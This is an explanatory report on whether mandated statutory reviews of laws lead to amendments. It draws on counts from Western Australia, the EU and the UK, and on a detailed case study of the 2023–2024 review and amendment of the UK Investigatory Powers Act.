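# Do mandated reviews of technology laws lead to changes in those laws?

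## What a review clause requires and how to tell whether it worked

A review clause requires someone to examine how a law is working, usually by a set date, in what is called a statutory review. Technology laws often have such clauses, including Britain's main surveillance statute, Australia's Online Safety Act, the privacy laws of Canada and Japan, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Garth Thornton, who drafted legislation in Western Australia and wrote a leading text on legislative drafting, defined review clauses as those that oblige a minister or another named person to review a law's operation after a specified period and to report to parliament "with appropriate recommendations". *The Western Australian Parliament's Relationship with the Executive* (Hickman, 2017) adopts this definition.

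Under that definition, a review clause requires someone to examine the law and report on it, but leaves ministers and legislators to decide whether to change it.

### Why legislatures write them

Legislators who regulate something new have to guess at the effects. A review clause lets them put off part of the judgement until they have experience to go on, so that Parliament, in Thornton's words, "does not attempt to speculate on the years ahead". *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) lists bioethics, genetics and artificial intelligence as fields where the science moves fast and lawmakers have too little evidence to settle on lasting rules.

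The other motive for including a review clause is bargaining. Members who dislike a bill but cannot stop it may accept it more readily if they know it will be reviewed, and a government in a hurry may find a review an easy concession. According to Molloy and colleagues, a promise to revisit a measure is often enough to soften opposition, even to terrorism laws.

The evidence for either motive is thin, and much of it concerns sunset clauses, under which all or part of a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions*, Dorssom (2023) found that paid legislatures were 37 percent less likely to use them, and concluded that less professional legislatures are less sure what their laws will do. Dorssom inferred this from the type of legislature and did not measure uncertainty directly. On bargaining, Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran an experiment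 in which participants rated their support for a law. Adding a sunset clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more supportive of conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more supportive of liberal ones. This counts against the idea that an expiry date wins over opponents in general, but it does not rule out bargaining among legislators, because rating a law in an experiment is very different from trading votes in a legislature.

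Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, warned in his foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues that legislators who expect a later review may take too much on trust, and that the review may then be perfunctory.

### Two clauses taken apart

Section 76A of Australia's National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007 is an unusually complete review clause, though it does not concern technology. *Post-legislative scrutiny in comparative perspective* (Mousmouti, 2025) prints it in full. It requires the Climate Change Authority to review the operation of the Act and of the detailed rules under it. The first review had to finish between 30 June 2016 and 31 December 2018, and each later one has to finish within five years of the previous deadline. The Authority must consult the public, give reasons for its recommendations, and analyse the costs and benefits of any action it wants the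 government to take. It must give its report to the minister and then publish it. The minister has 15 sitting days to table the report (formally present it to parliament). Within six months of receiving the report, the minister must also table the government's response to each recommendation.

Section 260 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs how police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and data about them, is much sparser. According to the Home Office's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), the Secretary of State had to prepare "a report on the operation of the Act" between May and November 2022, take account of any report on the Act by a parliamentary select committee, publish the result and lay it before Parliament. The reviewer was therefore the minister whose department is responsible for the Act. The Home Office report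 mentions no duty to consult the public, involve an outsider or issue a response, which would have meant the government responding to its own report.

The European Court of Auditors (2018) found in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* that the EU institutions had no agreed definition of a review clause. Legislators had ordered a "review", a "review of the functioning and effectiveness" or an "evaluation of the implementation". The auditors concluded that such terms left it unclear what the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to examine and what kind of document it would produce.

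### What a review clause is not

If nobody acts, a law with a sunset clause lapses, while a law with only a review clause stays as it was. The Investigatory Powers Act replaced a 2014 emergency law that was due to expire on 31 December 2016, so ministers needed a new statute by then or they would lose the powers. But expiry dates do not guarantee serious scrutiny. Sixteen sections of the USA Patriot Act were originally to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress reauthorised the Act several times after what Molloy and colleagues call very limited evaluation. Legislatures often use both clauses, so that a review informs the vote on renewal.

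Post-legislative scrutiny is a wider term that covers any examination of a law after it is passed, whether or not the law requires it. Some writers, including Mousmouti, use the term only for work by parliaments. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, instead defined it by its purpose in *Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2006), as finding out whether a law has met its policy objectives and how effectively. Much of this scrutiny is voluntary. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 had no review clause, so no law required a review, but a House of Lords committee set up in 2018 examined it. The Ministry of Justice sent the committee a preliminary assessment under a government policy of reconsidering Acts three to five years after they pass.

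Routine annual reporting differs from a review of the law. Section 234 of the Investigatory Powers Act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of the powers, to report each year to the Prime Minister with figures on warrants, safeguards and errors. A reviewer can use those figures, but the Commissioner does not have to address in the report whether Parliament should change the powers.

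### Who does the reviewing

Most often the reviewer is the responsible minister, which in practice means officials in the minister's department. Hickman found this arrangement to be usual in federal Australian law and in several of the states. Officials know how the law runs day to day, and the executive bears the cost, but the officials are also assessing their own work. When the Law Commission asked whether the department should ordinarily carry out the initial review, seven of the fourteen respondents who addressed the question disagreed, and only two agreed without qualification. The Study of Parliament Group expected objectors to say that a department would "overstate the gains and understate the losses".

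Parliamentary committees can question witnesses in public, and they don't run the law under review, so they have no record to defend. In Western Australia's upper house, the Legislative Council, their reports also come up for debate automatically, which may not be true of a minister's report. Sally Talbot, a member of that house, used arguments like these in 2010 to get a committee review written into a law that moved some planning decisions from local councils to panels with a majority of technical experts. Hickman, however, doubted that committees had the capacity to handle the number of review clauses in the state's laws.

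A third option is to appoint an outsider to do the review. Tasmania's Climate Change Act 2008 requires an independent review every four years and lists matters the review must address, including whether the state needs further legislation to meet its targets. The reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the appointment.

Legislatures can also assign the review to a regulator or another standing public body. A regulator has better data on the law than almost anyone, but it has an interest in its own powers and budget. The Australian clause partly avoids this conflict of interest by naming the Climate Change Authority as reviewer and treating the scheme's regulator as a separate body whose views the government may consider.

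### From clause to amendment

For a statutory review to change a law, someone has to start the review, deliver a report and publish it. The government then has to respond and introduce a bill, and the legislature has to enact it.

Some reviews never start. Western Australia's Child Care Services Act 2007 was due for review by August 2012, and the review was still outstanding when Alison Xamon, a member of the state's upper house, asked ministers for a list of overdue reviews. Doust and Hastings (2019) point out in *An Overview of Post-Legislative Scrutiny in Western Australia* that Parliament has no recourse against a minister who finishes a review late or never finishes it. About a third of the reviews they expected to find had not taken place. A review that does start may still produce no report, for instance if an election dissolves the committee conducting it.

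A completed review may still go unpublished. Doust and Hastings found one that officials had finished but no minister had tabled. Section 76A guards against this by requiring the reviewer to publish the report.

The European Court of Auditors found that the European Parliament and the Council, which pass EU laws, seldom reacted to the Commission's review reports within six months, though it acknowledged that both might use them later. The Commission itself can also leave even a clear finding out of its work on the next law. In November 2013, its review of the rules for approving motor vehicles acknowledged that the emissions tests might not represent real driving, so cars could exceed the legal pollution limits on the road. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions without taking this into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal, over cars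 that passed the tests but polluted far more on the road, broke in September 2015.

The last steps depend on parliamentary time. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Law Commission that its main worry was whether Parliament would find enough time to enact what reviews recommended. A bill can also fall at an election or lose the recommended provisions before it passes.

### Four questions to ask of any review

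Four questions, asked of every case, make reviews of very different laws comparable:

- Was the review on time?
- Was the reviewer independent, judged by appointment, terms of reference, access to evidence and control of publication?
- Did the government respond?
- Did an attributable amendment follow?

Whether a review was on time depends on how the clause is drafted. Section 76A treats a review as complete when the minister receives the report, which leaves little room for dispute. The planning clause that Talbot proposed required a committee to review the regulations "as soon as practicable after the expiry of 2 years". The panels began work in July 2011, the Legislative Council referred the regulations to a committee in October 2014, and the committee reported in September 2015. When the wording is that loose, the length of the wait is more informative than a judgment about whether the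 review was late.

Independence has to be taken apart because its elements can point in different directions. When the Home Office laid its section 260 report in February 2023, the Home Secretary also announced a separate review by David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, described the conditions of his work:

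- Appointment: a minister chose him, and he had written one of the reports on which the Act rested. He picked his own small team, subject to security vetting.
- Terms of reference, the written instructions that fix which questions a reviewer may examine: these confined him to changes the Home Office had marked as priorities. On some topics he made no recommendation because the Home Office, having reached no policy decision, asked him not to.
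- Access to evidence: he held numerous meetings with all three intelligence services and had a secure room in which to read classified documents.
- Control of publication: the report went to the Home Office for a security check, which led to relatively minor changes. Anderson wrote that nobody had pressed him to alter his views.

He could reach his own conclusions, but only on the questions he was given. Terms of reference therefore deserve particular suspicion. Doust and Hastings observe that unless the law itself sets them, the review may not centre on the concern that led parliament to require it.

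The useful test of a government's response is whether it answered each recommendation and gave reasons for those it rejected. Agreeing to a recommendation in principle counts as a response, but it does not yet change the law.

### Did the review cause the amendment?

An attributable amendment is a change in the law that a review recommended and that would probably not have happened at that time, or in that form, without the review. We can check the first condition by comparing the review with the amendment, but the second is always a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

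Laws can change for other reasons while they are under review. In June 2022, during the period set for the section 260 report, the High Court ruled that the UK's intelligence agencies must get independent authorisation for certain requests for communications data. The government prepared regulations to amend the Act, and the Home Office said this was because of the judgment. Western Australia's child care law is a starker case, because it was extensively amended through a national reform programme while its statutory review was overdue and still not done. A tally of laws that had a review clause and later changed would count both as successes.

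In the planning panels case, the government tabled amended regulations while the committee was still taking evidence, based on a review the planning department had run itself. According to Hickman, the committee complained that this had hampered its work, since some of the rules it was examining no longer existed. The committee's report came out months after the amendments, so it cannot have caused them. It is harder to say whether the prospect of a committee review pushed the department to act first. If it did, the clause did some good that comparing the recommendations with the amendments would not reveal.

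A change in the law after a review is therefore weak evidence that the review caused it. It is better to check whether the government already wanted the change before the review began, whether ministers cited the review when they introduced the bill, and whether the bill follows the reviewer's version where that differs from the government's. The third check can be applied to Anderson's report. The Home Office wanted to loosen one of the existing conditions for using internet connection records, which show the online services a device has connected to, so that investigators could look for unknown suspects. Anderson agreed with the aim but proposed a new, separate condition, open only to the intelligence agencies and only for national security and serious crime. If Parliament enacted that version, its form would be attributable to the review, although the government already wanted to legislate.

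A review that examines a law properly and finds that it needs no amendment has done what the clause required. The Hansard Society, a research body that studies the UK Parliament, told the Law Commission that scrutiny should not be merely "an exercise in the identification of failure" and should also record what works. Counting such a review as a failure would reward reviewers for recommending unnecessary changes. How much weight its finding deserves depends on who made it. In the section 260 report, the Home Office found "no case for systemic change" to the role of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. That may well be right, but the Home Office was judging an arrangement it had itself brought to Parliament, and the same finding would be more credible from an outsider with full access to the evidence.

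## What counts across hundreds of laws show

Researchers and auditors have counted reviews of all kinds of laws in Western Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and found that many were late in all three places. The counts provide much less evidence about whether the laws then changed, because only the Western Australian study traced amendments, and only for four reviews. None of the counts tests whether a review caused an amendment, but they do provide a baseline for how an ordinary review clause performs.

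### How many reviews took place, and how many on time

Legislatures differ greatly in how often they require a review. Doust and Hastings searched databases and parliamentary papers and found that 68 of the 706 Acts Western Australia passed between 2001 and 2012, or about one in ten, required ministers to carry out a review. Review clauses are routine in the EU, where the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* found them in 32 of the 34 laws it checked from mid-2014 to 2016.

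Of the 68 Western Australian reviews, 16 were not yet due or concerned an Act that parliament had since repealed. Ministers should have delivered the other 52, but they completed 34 (65 percent) and 18 were missing. Only nine arrived on time, which is 26 percent of the completed reviews but 17 percent of those due. The 17 percent figure is the better measure of compliance, because leaving out missing reviews lets a government look more punctual by skipping the ones it would have finished late. Doust and Hastings write that ministers tabled over 80 percent of reviews late, but that is true only if missing reviews count as late. Among completed reviews, 74 percent were late.

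On average, late reports came three years after the deadline, close to a full four-year parliamentary term, and missing reports were already 5.1 years overdue. Workload is a poor excuse, since the clauses required the whole government to table only about three reviews a year.

More detailed drafting did not help much either. Half of the 52 clauses listed particular matters for the minister to consider, and the other half required only a review of the Act's "operation and effectiveness". Ministers completed 17 reviews under each kind of clause, with five on time under the detailed clauses and four under the broad ones. Detailed clauses may still produce better reviews, but the study did not measure quality. Only two of the 68 clauses required the minister to consider whether the Act's policy objectives were still valid, and ministers had tabled neither of those reviews.

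Doust and Hastings were judging how well ministers obeyed the state parliament, where Hastings worked and Doust was president of the upper house. But their numbers come from public records that others can check, and the two also blame parliament for ignoring the reports it received.

The European Commission's reviews were late about as often, but by less. The European Court of Auditors examined reviews from 2013 to 2016 in the four Commission departments covering the environment, industry, home affairs and health, and found that 69 of 85 (81 percent) were late, by just over a year on average. Full evaluations and "fitness checks", which assess several related laws together, ran more than 16 months late. The auditors partly excused the delays because member states had often been slow to apply the law or send in data, and some reviews went further than the law required. Deadlines could also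 be unrealistic. One law required a full evaluation three years after it took effect, although the Commission's guidance calls for at least three full years of data first. The auditors were more critical of the Commission for rarely telling the European Parliament or the Council why a report was late.

Many clauses in EU laws require only a report on how member states are applying the law, which is less work than an evaluation. Van Voorst and Mastenbroek (2017), in *Enforcement tool or strategic instrument?*, found that the Commission evaluated only a minority of major EU laws, although it officially aimed to evaluate all of them periodically. One possible motive for not evaluating a law is that the evaluation may lead to changes, or even a repeal, that the Commission does not want (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, 2016).

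The newest figures come from the UK and concern regulations, the detailed rules that ministers make under Acts. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Case Histories* (2025) explains that a 2015 Act requires ministers who make or amend regulations on business to include a review clause or say why one is not appropriate. Departments must then carry out a "post-implementation review", normally within five years and every five years after. The committee, which advises the government and checks the quality of these reviews, reported in 2021 that departments were finishing only 40 percent on time, and it repeated that figure in *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025).

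That league table came with promises from the most senior officials in the eight departments with the largest backlogs. In April 2025, 85 reviews were overdue, over 40 percent of them on transport measures, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). By July the transport department had completed 26 of its 36 overdue reviews. The overall total fell to 47 by December. It was still 47 in May 2026, the committee reported in *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), because new reviews were becoming overdue while departments worked through the old ones. Public pressure seems to have reduced the backlog when the legal duty alone had not, but mainly by clearing old cases.

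A completion rate can't be calculated from a backlog alone, because it also depends on how many reviews were due in total. A backlog can also shrink without anyone completing a review. For example, the science and technology department removed one overdue review from its list after new legislation took effect. The government's list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2025*, includes a warning that it may be incomplete.

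Reviews of UK Acts of Parliament mostly depend on a government promise instead of a legal duty. Since 2008, departments have been supposed to review each Act after three to five years and send the relevant House of Commons committee a memorandum on how it is working. *Post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament* (Caygill, 2021) examined 102 Acts from the parliamentary sessions between 2010 and 2014 and found memoranda for 11 of them, or about 11 percent, compared with Western Australia's 65 percent. A legal duty may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is rough because the two governments differ in many other ways. Caygill also notes that leaving the EU was taking up officials' time in the later years.

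### What parliaments did with the reports

In Western Australia, members discussed in the chamber 20 of the 34 completed reviews, 12 of them within two years of tabling. None led to a select committee inquiry into the Act reviewed. Parliament also never set up a select committee to pursue the late or missing reviews, which Doust and Hastings regard as a missed chance to encourage ministers to comply.

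The European Court of Auditors found that the EU's legislators seldom react promptly to Commission reports. It examined agendas and minutes covering 77 reports and found that the European Parliament had reacted to 17 of them within six months, and the Council to 27. The Council is made up of member states' governments, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports that most of them do not use the Commission's evaluations to decide their negotiating positions.

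Reviews that committees carry out themselves can also get little attention. In 20 years, Western Australian committees conducted only four reviews of Acts, all because a clause required them. For one of these, on racing and betting, the committee held 48 public hearings and heard 111 witnesses. Only three members spoke about its report, all of whom had sat on the committee.

When the UK House of Lords examines an Act, it usually sets up a temporary committee, which dissolves after reporting and before the government responds. Its members can still push for its recommendations individually. For example, the committee on the Equality Act 2010 recommended that councils be able to make disabled access a condition of an alcohol licence. Its chair, Baroness Deech, later proposed the change as an amendment to a bill, but the amendment failed.

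### How often the law changed

The European Court of Auditors found that 79 of 88 completed EU reviews gave clear conclusions or next steps, though these did not necessarily involve legislation. It did not count how many reviews led to an amendment. Almost all the reviews were public, so outsiders could read what the Commission intended to do, but none of the four departments in the audit routinely reported whether it had followed through.

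Doust and Hastings traced amendments only after the four committee reviews, not after the 34 reviews by ministers, so their main dataset cannot show whether the ministers' reviews changed the law. In the committee reports, 56 percent of recommendations called for a change in legislation, and parliament had made 11 percent of those changes. Eight of the nine changes it made came from just one of the four reviews. The average wait for a change ranged from 55 to 88 months.

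Caygill has much more data on recommendations, but measured whether the government accepted them, not whether the law changed. Between 2008 and 2019, UK parliamentary committees held 23 full inquiries into how Acts were working. These covered 23 Acts in total, a small fraction of those available. *Did you get the memo?* (Chesterman, 2020) cites an earlier count by Caygill in which only 7.6 percent of 344 eligible Acts had received any formal or informal scrutiny of this kind. Most of the inquiries were voluntary, so they show more about how governments treat committee recommendations than about how review clauses work.

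The 23 inquiries produced 573 recommendations. The government accepted 26 percent outright and another 14 percent in part, usually within two or three months. It rejected 37 percent wholly or partly, gave no clear answer to 14 percent and did not respond to 9 percent. Caygill also graded each recommendation by how much the government would have to do to carry it out.

| What the recommendation asked for | Number | Accepted, fully or partly | Rejected, fully or partly |
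|---|---|---|---|
| No action, such as endorsing current policy | 15 | 73% | 7% |
| Small action, such as publishing information or guidance | 209 | 55% | 23% |
| Lower medium action, such as more training or a pilot | 103 | 40% | 39% |
| Mid-range action, such as a new policy, new regulations or a minor amendment to an Act | 188 | 30% | 43% |
| Upper medium action, such as a substantial amendment to an Act | 51 | 16% | 69% |
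| Large action, such as a new Act or the repeal of one | 7 | 0% | 86% |

The overall acceptance rate of 40 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often Acts change. The two strongest categories, which would include most serious changes to an Act, contain 58 recommendations. The government accepted about eight of them, only two outright. Committees seem to anticipate this, since 40 percent of all their recommendations required little or no action. "It is better to achieve something than nothing", one committee clerk told Caygill. Some rejected proposals may also succeed later, because a report can shift the debate and the government may change its mind after two or three years. Caygill's figures cover only the government's first response, so they would not include these later successes or show whether the government carried out the recommendations it accepted.

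Caygill's eight of 58 is 14 percent, close to Western Australia's 11 percent. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Western Australian study counted changes made and Caygill counted promises to make changes. But both figures suggest that governments seldom take up the legislative changes that parliamentary committees recommend after a review. Neither figure covers reviews that ministers carry out themselves.

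Regulations ought to be easier to change than Acts, because ministers can usually amend them using delegated powers, which let them alter details without a new Act. Yet the Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) reports "many cases" in which a review made a well-supported recommendation to amend a regulation and no action followed. It gives no number from which to calculate a rate, but these cases suggest that a shortage of parliamentary time is not the only obstacle. The committee wants every review that recommends a change to come with a timetable and a named official or team responsible for the change.

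### Why governments leave findings unused

Van Voorst and Zwaan (2019), in *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*, expected to find that the Commission ignores evaluations when someone powerful objects to the changes, but they did not find this. From a dataset of 313 Commission evaluations, they chose three of high quality with different outcomes, so that poor research could not explain why the Commission ignored one. They compared each evaluation's recommendations with the Commission's later proposals and conducted 19 interviews with officials, members of the European Parliament, interest groups and the consultants who had written the evaluations.

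The Commission followed almost all the recommendations of a 2008 evaluation of the rules on selling seeds, even though groups representing small seed producers objected to part of its plan. The European Parliament rejected the resulting bill in March 2014. This case would be a success in a count of how often the Commission uses evaluations but a failure in a count of amendments.

Only one of the three was a statutory review. An EU regulation on cooperation between national consumer protection authorities required an evaluation after five years, and consultants delivered it in 2012 with seven main recommendations. The Commission put five of them into a bill in 2016, although many member states opposed some of the new powers. But the Commission had long wanted two of the most disputed changes, so the evaluation did little to put those on the agenda. Of the two recommendations it left out, one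 would have needed extra staff while the Commission was cutting posts, and officials found the other contradictory.

The third evaluation, in 2010, recommended that the Commission consider extending animal welfare law to all species. The responsible department was preparing a draft in 2014 when the Commission's central secretariat told it to wait for the new leadership under Jean-Claude Juncker. The new Commission wanted to show it was legislating less, and animal welfare was not among its priorities, so the draft went no further. Some farmers' groups and member states had opposed new legislation, but none of the interviewees thought this opposition was decisive. One said the Commission's leaders almost never read such evaluations.

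Van Voorst and Zwaan conclude that low political priority, combined with a wish to pass fewer laws, can be enough to stop the Commission from acting on a good evaluation. Three cases from one department cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that the Commission can propose a change despite opposition, and that an evaluation can lead to no change even when no one important disputes its findings.

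The European Court of Auditors found that 27 of the 32 legislative initiatives in the Commission's 2017 programme drew on earlier reviews. That count covers only laws the Commission had already decided to propose, so it leaves out every review that led to no proposal, such as the animal welfare evaluation. The Commission could therefore consult reviews for most of its proposals and still seldom legislate because of one. The auditors also checked 29 impact assessments from 2014 to 2016 and found that six mentioned no earlier review, for no apparent reason.

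### What the counts can say about technology laws

No study here reports separate results for technology laws. Doust and Hastings give no breakdown by subject, and their Acts date from 2012 or earlier. The auditors examined four departments, none responsible for digital policy or data protection, and their sample ended before the Commission's first report on the General Data Protection Regulation was due. Caygill's list contains two laws on information and surveillance, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, too few for a separate rate. In May 2026 the UK's science and technology department had four of the 47 overdue reviews of regulations, but the Regulatory Policy Committee did not publish how many reviews the department had completed on time.

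Reviews of technology laws could lead to amendments more or less often than average. Technology changes quickly, so a review that arrives three years late may describe services people no longer use. However, technology laws may also matter more to governments than seed certification does. If van Voorst and Zwaan are right about political priority, reviews of technology laws should lead to amendments more often than these averages suggest, at least while ministers want to legislate on the subject. But ministers might well have changed the law then without the review.

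## United Kingdom: the review of the Investigatory Powers Act

Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 within fifteen months of receiving the statutory review. That is fast compared with Western Australia, where changes recommended by committees took 55 to 88 months on average. But the Home Office wrote the review, and it wanted most of the changes. David Anderson, the outside reviewer, improved some of them, but his review was commissioned separately and no law required it.

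### The emergency law of 2014

In July 2014 Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act (DRIPA) as an emergency measure. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down the directive under which phone and internet companies kept records of their customers' communications, and the government wanted British companies to go on keeping them. DRIPA was due to expire at the end of 2016, and it required the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a post Anderson held from 2011 to 2017, to review investigatory powers in general.

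In his June 2015 report, *A Question of Trust*, Anderson wrote that years of patching had made the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, then the main surveillance statute, "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates". Privacy International, a campaign group that has repeatedly sued the intelligence agencies, quoted this passage in a briefing and agreed that Parliament should replace the law. The law reform charity JUSTICE had wanted the statute repealed since at least 2011, according to its *Snooping law for a digital age*.

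The Investigatory Powers Act followed in 2016. The Home Office credits three reviews with shaping it: Anderson's, one by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and one by a panel that the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, convened. Together they made 198 recommendations. At least two parts of the Act follow them closely:

- Anderson had advised against making companies keep data about other firms' services running over their networks until somebody made a compelling case for it. The government ruled this out through its own amendment in the House of Lords, though British phone and internet companies had also fought the idea.
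- The Intelligence and Security Committee had revealed in March 2015 that the agencies were using large datasets about the general public, and it recommended putting judicial oversight of them into statute. That became Part 7 of the Act.

Seven years later the government set out to loosen both.

It is hard to say how much of this Parliament would have enacted without the review that DRIPA required. Ministers had promised new legislation while DRIPA was still going through Parliament, and the expiry date meant they had to keep that promise. But in March 2016, JUSTICE's *Investigatory Powers Bill 2016* (2016) complained that ministers were working to a timetable fixed by the sunset clause and had taken very little time. Most plausibly, the expiry date determined when Parliament would legislate, and the reviews influenced what it passed.

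### The section 260 report

The 2016 Act had no expiry date, only a review clause in section 260. The clause gave the Home Office from late May to late November 2022 to prepare its report, but set no deadline for publishing it or laying it before Parliament.

The Home Secretary laid the report before Parliament on 9 February 2023 and said it had been "prepared between May and November 2022". By this account, the Home Office prepared the report within the required window, though Parliament received it about ten weeks after the window closed. Outsiders could not check when officials finished the report, but the published text is consistent with the claim because it describes a rule change due in January 2023 as still to come.

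The clause did not require the Home Office to tell anyone that a review was under way. In January 2023, after the review period had ended, Computer Weekly's *Experts concerned over silence around government obligation to review UK surveillance laws* reported that lawyers and security specialists did not know what the government was planning. The department declined to answer the magazine's questions. On 23 January the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, told MPs that the Home Office had carried out an internal review in 2022, so it was already too late for anyone outside government to influence it.

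The specialists' priorities differed from the Home Office's. Peter Sommer, a computer forensics expert, wanted courts to be able to hear intercepted messages as evidence. Eric Kind, who runs a data rights agency, wanted the review to examine how artificial intelligence had changed the effect of bulk surveillance on privacy. The Home Office considered intercept evidence but kept the ban, citing a 2014 estimate that a lawful system would cost between £4.25 billion and £9.25 billion over 20 years. It discussed AI mainly as a tool the agencies would need.

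Most contributors to the review had an interest in the powers. The Home Office thanked officials from more than a dozen bodies, all of them police forces, intelligence agencies or government departments except the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the use of the powers. Section 260 provided for only one outside view, a select committee report on the Act, but none of the committees that the Home Office consulted intended to write one.

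The department concluded that the Act had broadly achieved its aims but that a few parts needed immediate change. It argued that some oversight rules were stopping the agencies from working with each other and with partners.

### Anderson's second commission

On 16 January 2023, before the report was public, the government commissioned Anderson to examine the changes the Home Office was considering and gave him three months. According to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the Home Secretary appointed him partly because independent scrutiny had proved valuable before the 2016 Act. The review that DRIPA required may therefore have helped bring about a voluntary one eight years later.

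His terms of reference show that ministers were already considering a bill. His task was to inform "a potential legislative reform package", which ministers would bring forward "as soon as parliamentary time allows". He submitted his report on 17 April 2023, and the government published it in June. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, in effect the government's response to both reviews, received royal assent on 25 April 2024.

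### Datasets with little or no privacy

A bulk personal dataset is a collection of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence agencies. Under Part 7 of the 2016 Act, an agency needed a warrant to keep and search one. A Secretary of State had to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, had to approve it. This "double lock" applied even to data that anyone could download.

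Anderson found the warrant system cumbersome. At MI5, obtaining a new warrant took a median of more than three months. Agency staff working beside the armed forces overseas could not receive a dataset that the military already held on another terminal in the same room. The agencies also wanted to use ordinary public data to train machine-learning models, for example to spot weapons in photographs. They said that commercial partners could use the same data freely.

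The agencies, through the Home Office, proposed lighter rules for data in which people have a low or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers and online encyclopaedias. A senior manager inside the agency would approve each dataset. Anderson supported the new category but objected to two features of the plan.

The agencies had suggested four factors for deciding what counted as low privacy, including the nature of the data and how far it was already in public use. Early discussions included the possibility that satisfying any one factor might be enough. Anderson argued for weighing all of them together. He gave the example of hackers dumping highly sensitive records in an obscure part of the dark web. The records would be publicly available, but the people in them would not have consented and few others would know the records were there.

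His larger objection was to letting the agencies approve their own classifications, because they would "always have an interest" in classifying a dataset as low privacy. He recommended that a Judicial Commissioner approve the classification in advance. To keep this quick, a minister and a Judicial Commissioner could approve whole classes of data, and the agencies could then add individual datasets to them.

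The 2024 Act creates the new category and requires Judicial Commissioners to approve authorisations for it. Of the amendments in this case, this is the one most clearly attributable to the review, because the agencies had asked to approve the datasets themselves and Parliament instead enacted the outside check that Anderson proposed. At the time, MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20 percent of their datasets would qualify for the category, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, estimated close to 8 percent.

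### Internet connection records

The Home Office also wanted to use internet connection records to find unknown suspects. The existing rule allowed investigators to identify who had used an online service only if they already knew when the person had used it. They could not search for patterns, such as a device connecting to banking apps and to a fraudster's control server at the same time.

A trial had shown that the records could be useful. It focused on websites that existed solely to provide illegal images of children and identified more than 120 suspects, of whom intelligence checks could confirm only four as previously known to the authorities. But the trial ran under the existing rules, so it did not test the wider searches the Home Office was proposing. Graham Smith, a respondent to Anderson's consultation, argued that Parliament had expected the records to be useful and had still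 deliberately set strict conditions for using them. On that view, evidence that the records are useful is not in itself a reason to relax those conditions.

As the first section explained, Anderson proposed a separate new condition, which he recommended limiting to the intelligence agencies "at least in the first instance". Parliament enacted the condition with limits on its purposes close to those he suggested, so the form of the amendment is partly attributable to him. But the government did not accept his limit on who could use it, and Parliament also opened it to the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime.

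### Phones with foreign SIM cards

The third proposal concerned visitors who use a foreign SIM card in Britain. Under a new way of handling roaming, their calls go straight to the network in their home country, and the British operator no longer has a record of them. The government can order operators to retain communications data, but section 87(4) of the 2016 Act stopped it from demanding data about other companies' services. The Home Office feared that this would make visitors' call records unavailable, and said this effect was unintended.

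British operators disagreed and told Anderson that the safeguard was "working exactly as intended". They said they would have to inspect data traffic intrusively to reconstruct records they did not hold, and that the results would not be good enough for court. They added that foreign networks could use encryption to prevent the reconstruction altogether. The Home Office replied that the encryption risk was manageable and that sending retention orders to large numbers of foreign operators would be cumbersome.

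Anderson said he had no basis for judging the costs and benefits, but he endorsed the proposal because police had always had access to such records and a minister and a Judicial Commissioner would still have to approve each order. Parliament amended section 87(4), and the Home Office's notes on the Act still refer to "unintended consequences", which the operators had disputed. Anderson's endorsement may have helped the measure through Parliament, but he did not change it, so there is little reason to attribute the amendment to him.

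### The smaller proposals

Anderson made 18 recommendations, many of them on administrative points. The government's treatment of his advice varied, as five of the smaller proposals show.

| Proposal | Anderson's answer | The 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Make dataset warrants last 12 months instead of six | Agreed | Enacted |
| Let officials carry out more of the agency heads' duties on datasets | Agreed, except for the duty to stop activity when a judge refuses an urgent warrant | Enacted with his exception |
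| Let another minister stand in for the Prime Minister in approving warrants for legislators' communications | Agreed, including for conflicts of interest, and advised against an "urgent cases" limit | Enacted for urgent cases only, and not for conflicts of interest |
| Give legal cover when a search of bulk data picks up people outside the terms of the warrant | No recommendation, because the Commissioner's office thought a new law might be unnecessary | Not enacted |
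| Enforce data retention orders against companies abroad | No recommendation, because the government had not settled its policy | Enacted |

Anderson kept a safeguard that the original proposal would have removed, both on agency heads' duties and on judicial approval of datasets. The Act is stricter than he advised on stand-ins for the Prime Minister. The overseas enforcement power is the hardest change to credit to the review. The government asked him about it but left it out of the section 260 report and the list of topics for public comment, then legislated although he had made no recommendation.

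### Provisions that came from neither review

Some of the most disputed parts of the 2024 Act, those on notices, were unrelated to either review. Notices are orders that require telecoms and internet companies to retain data or maintain the technical means of giving the authorities access to it.

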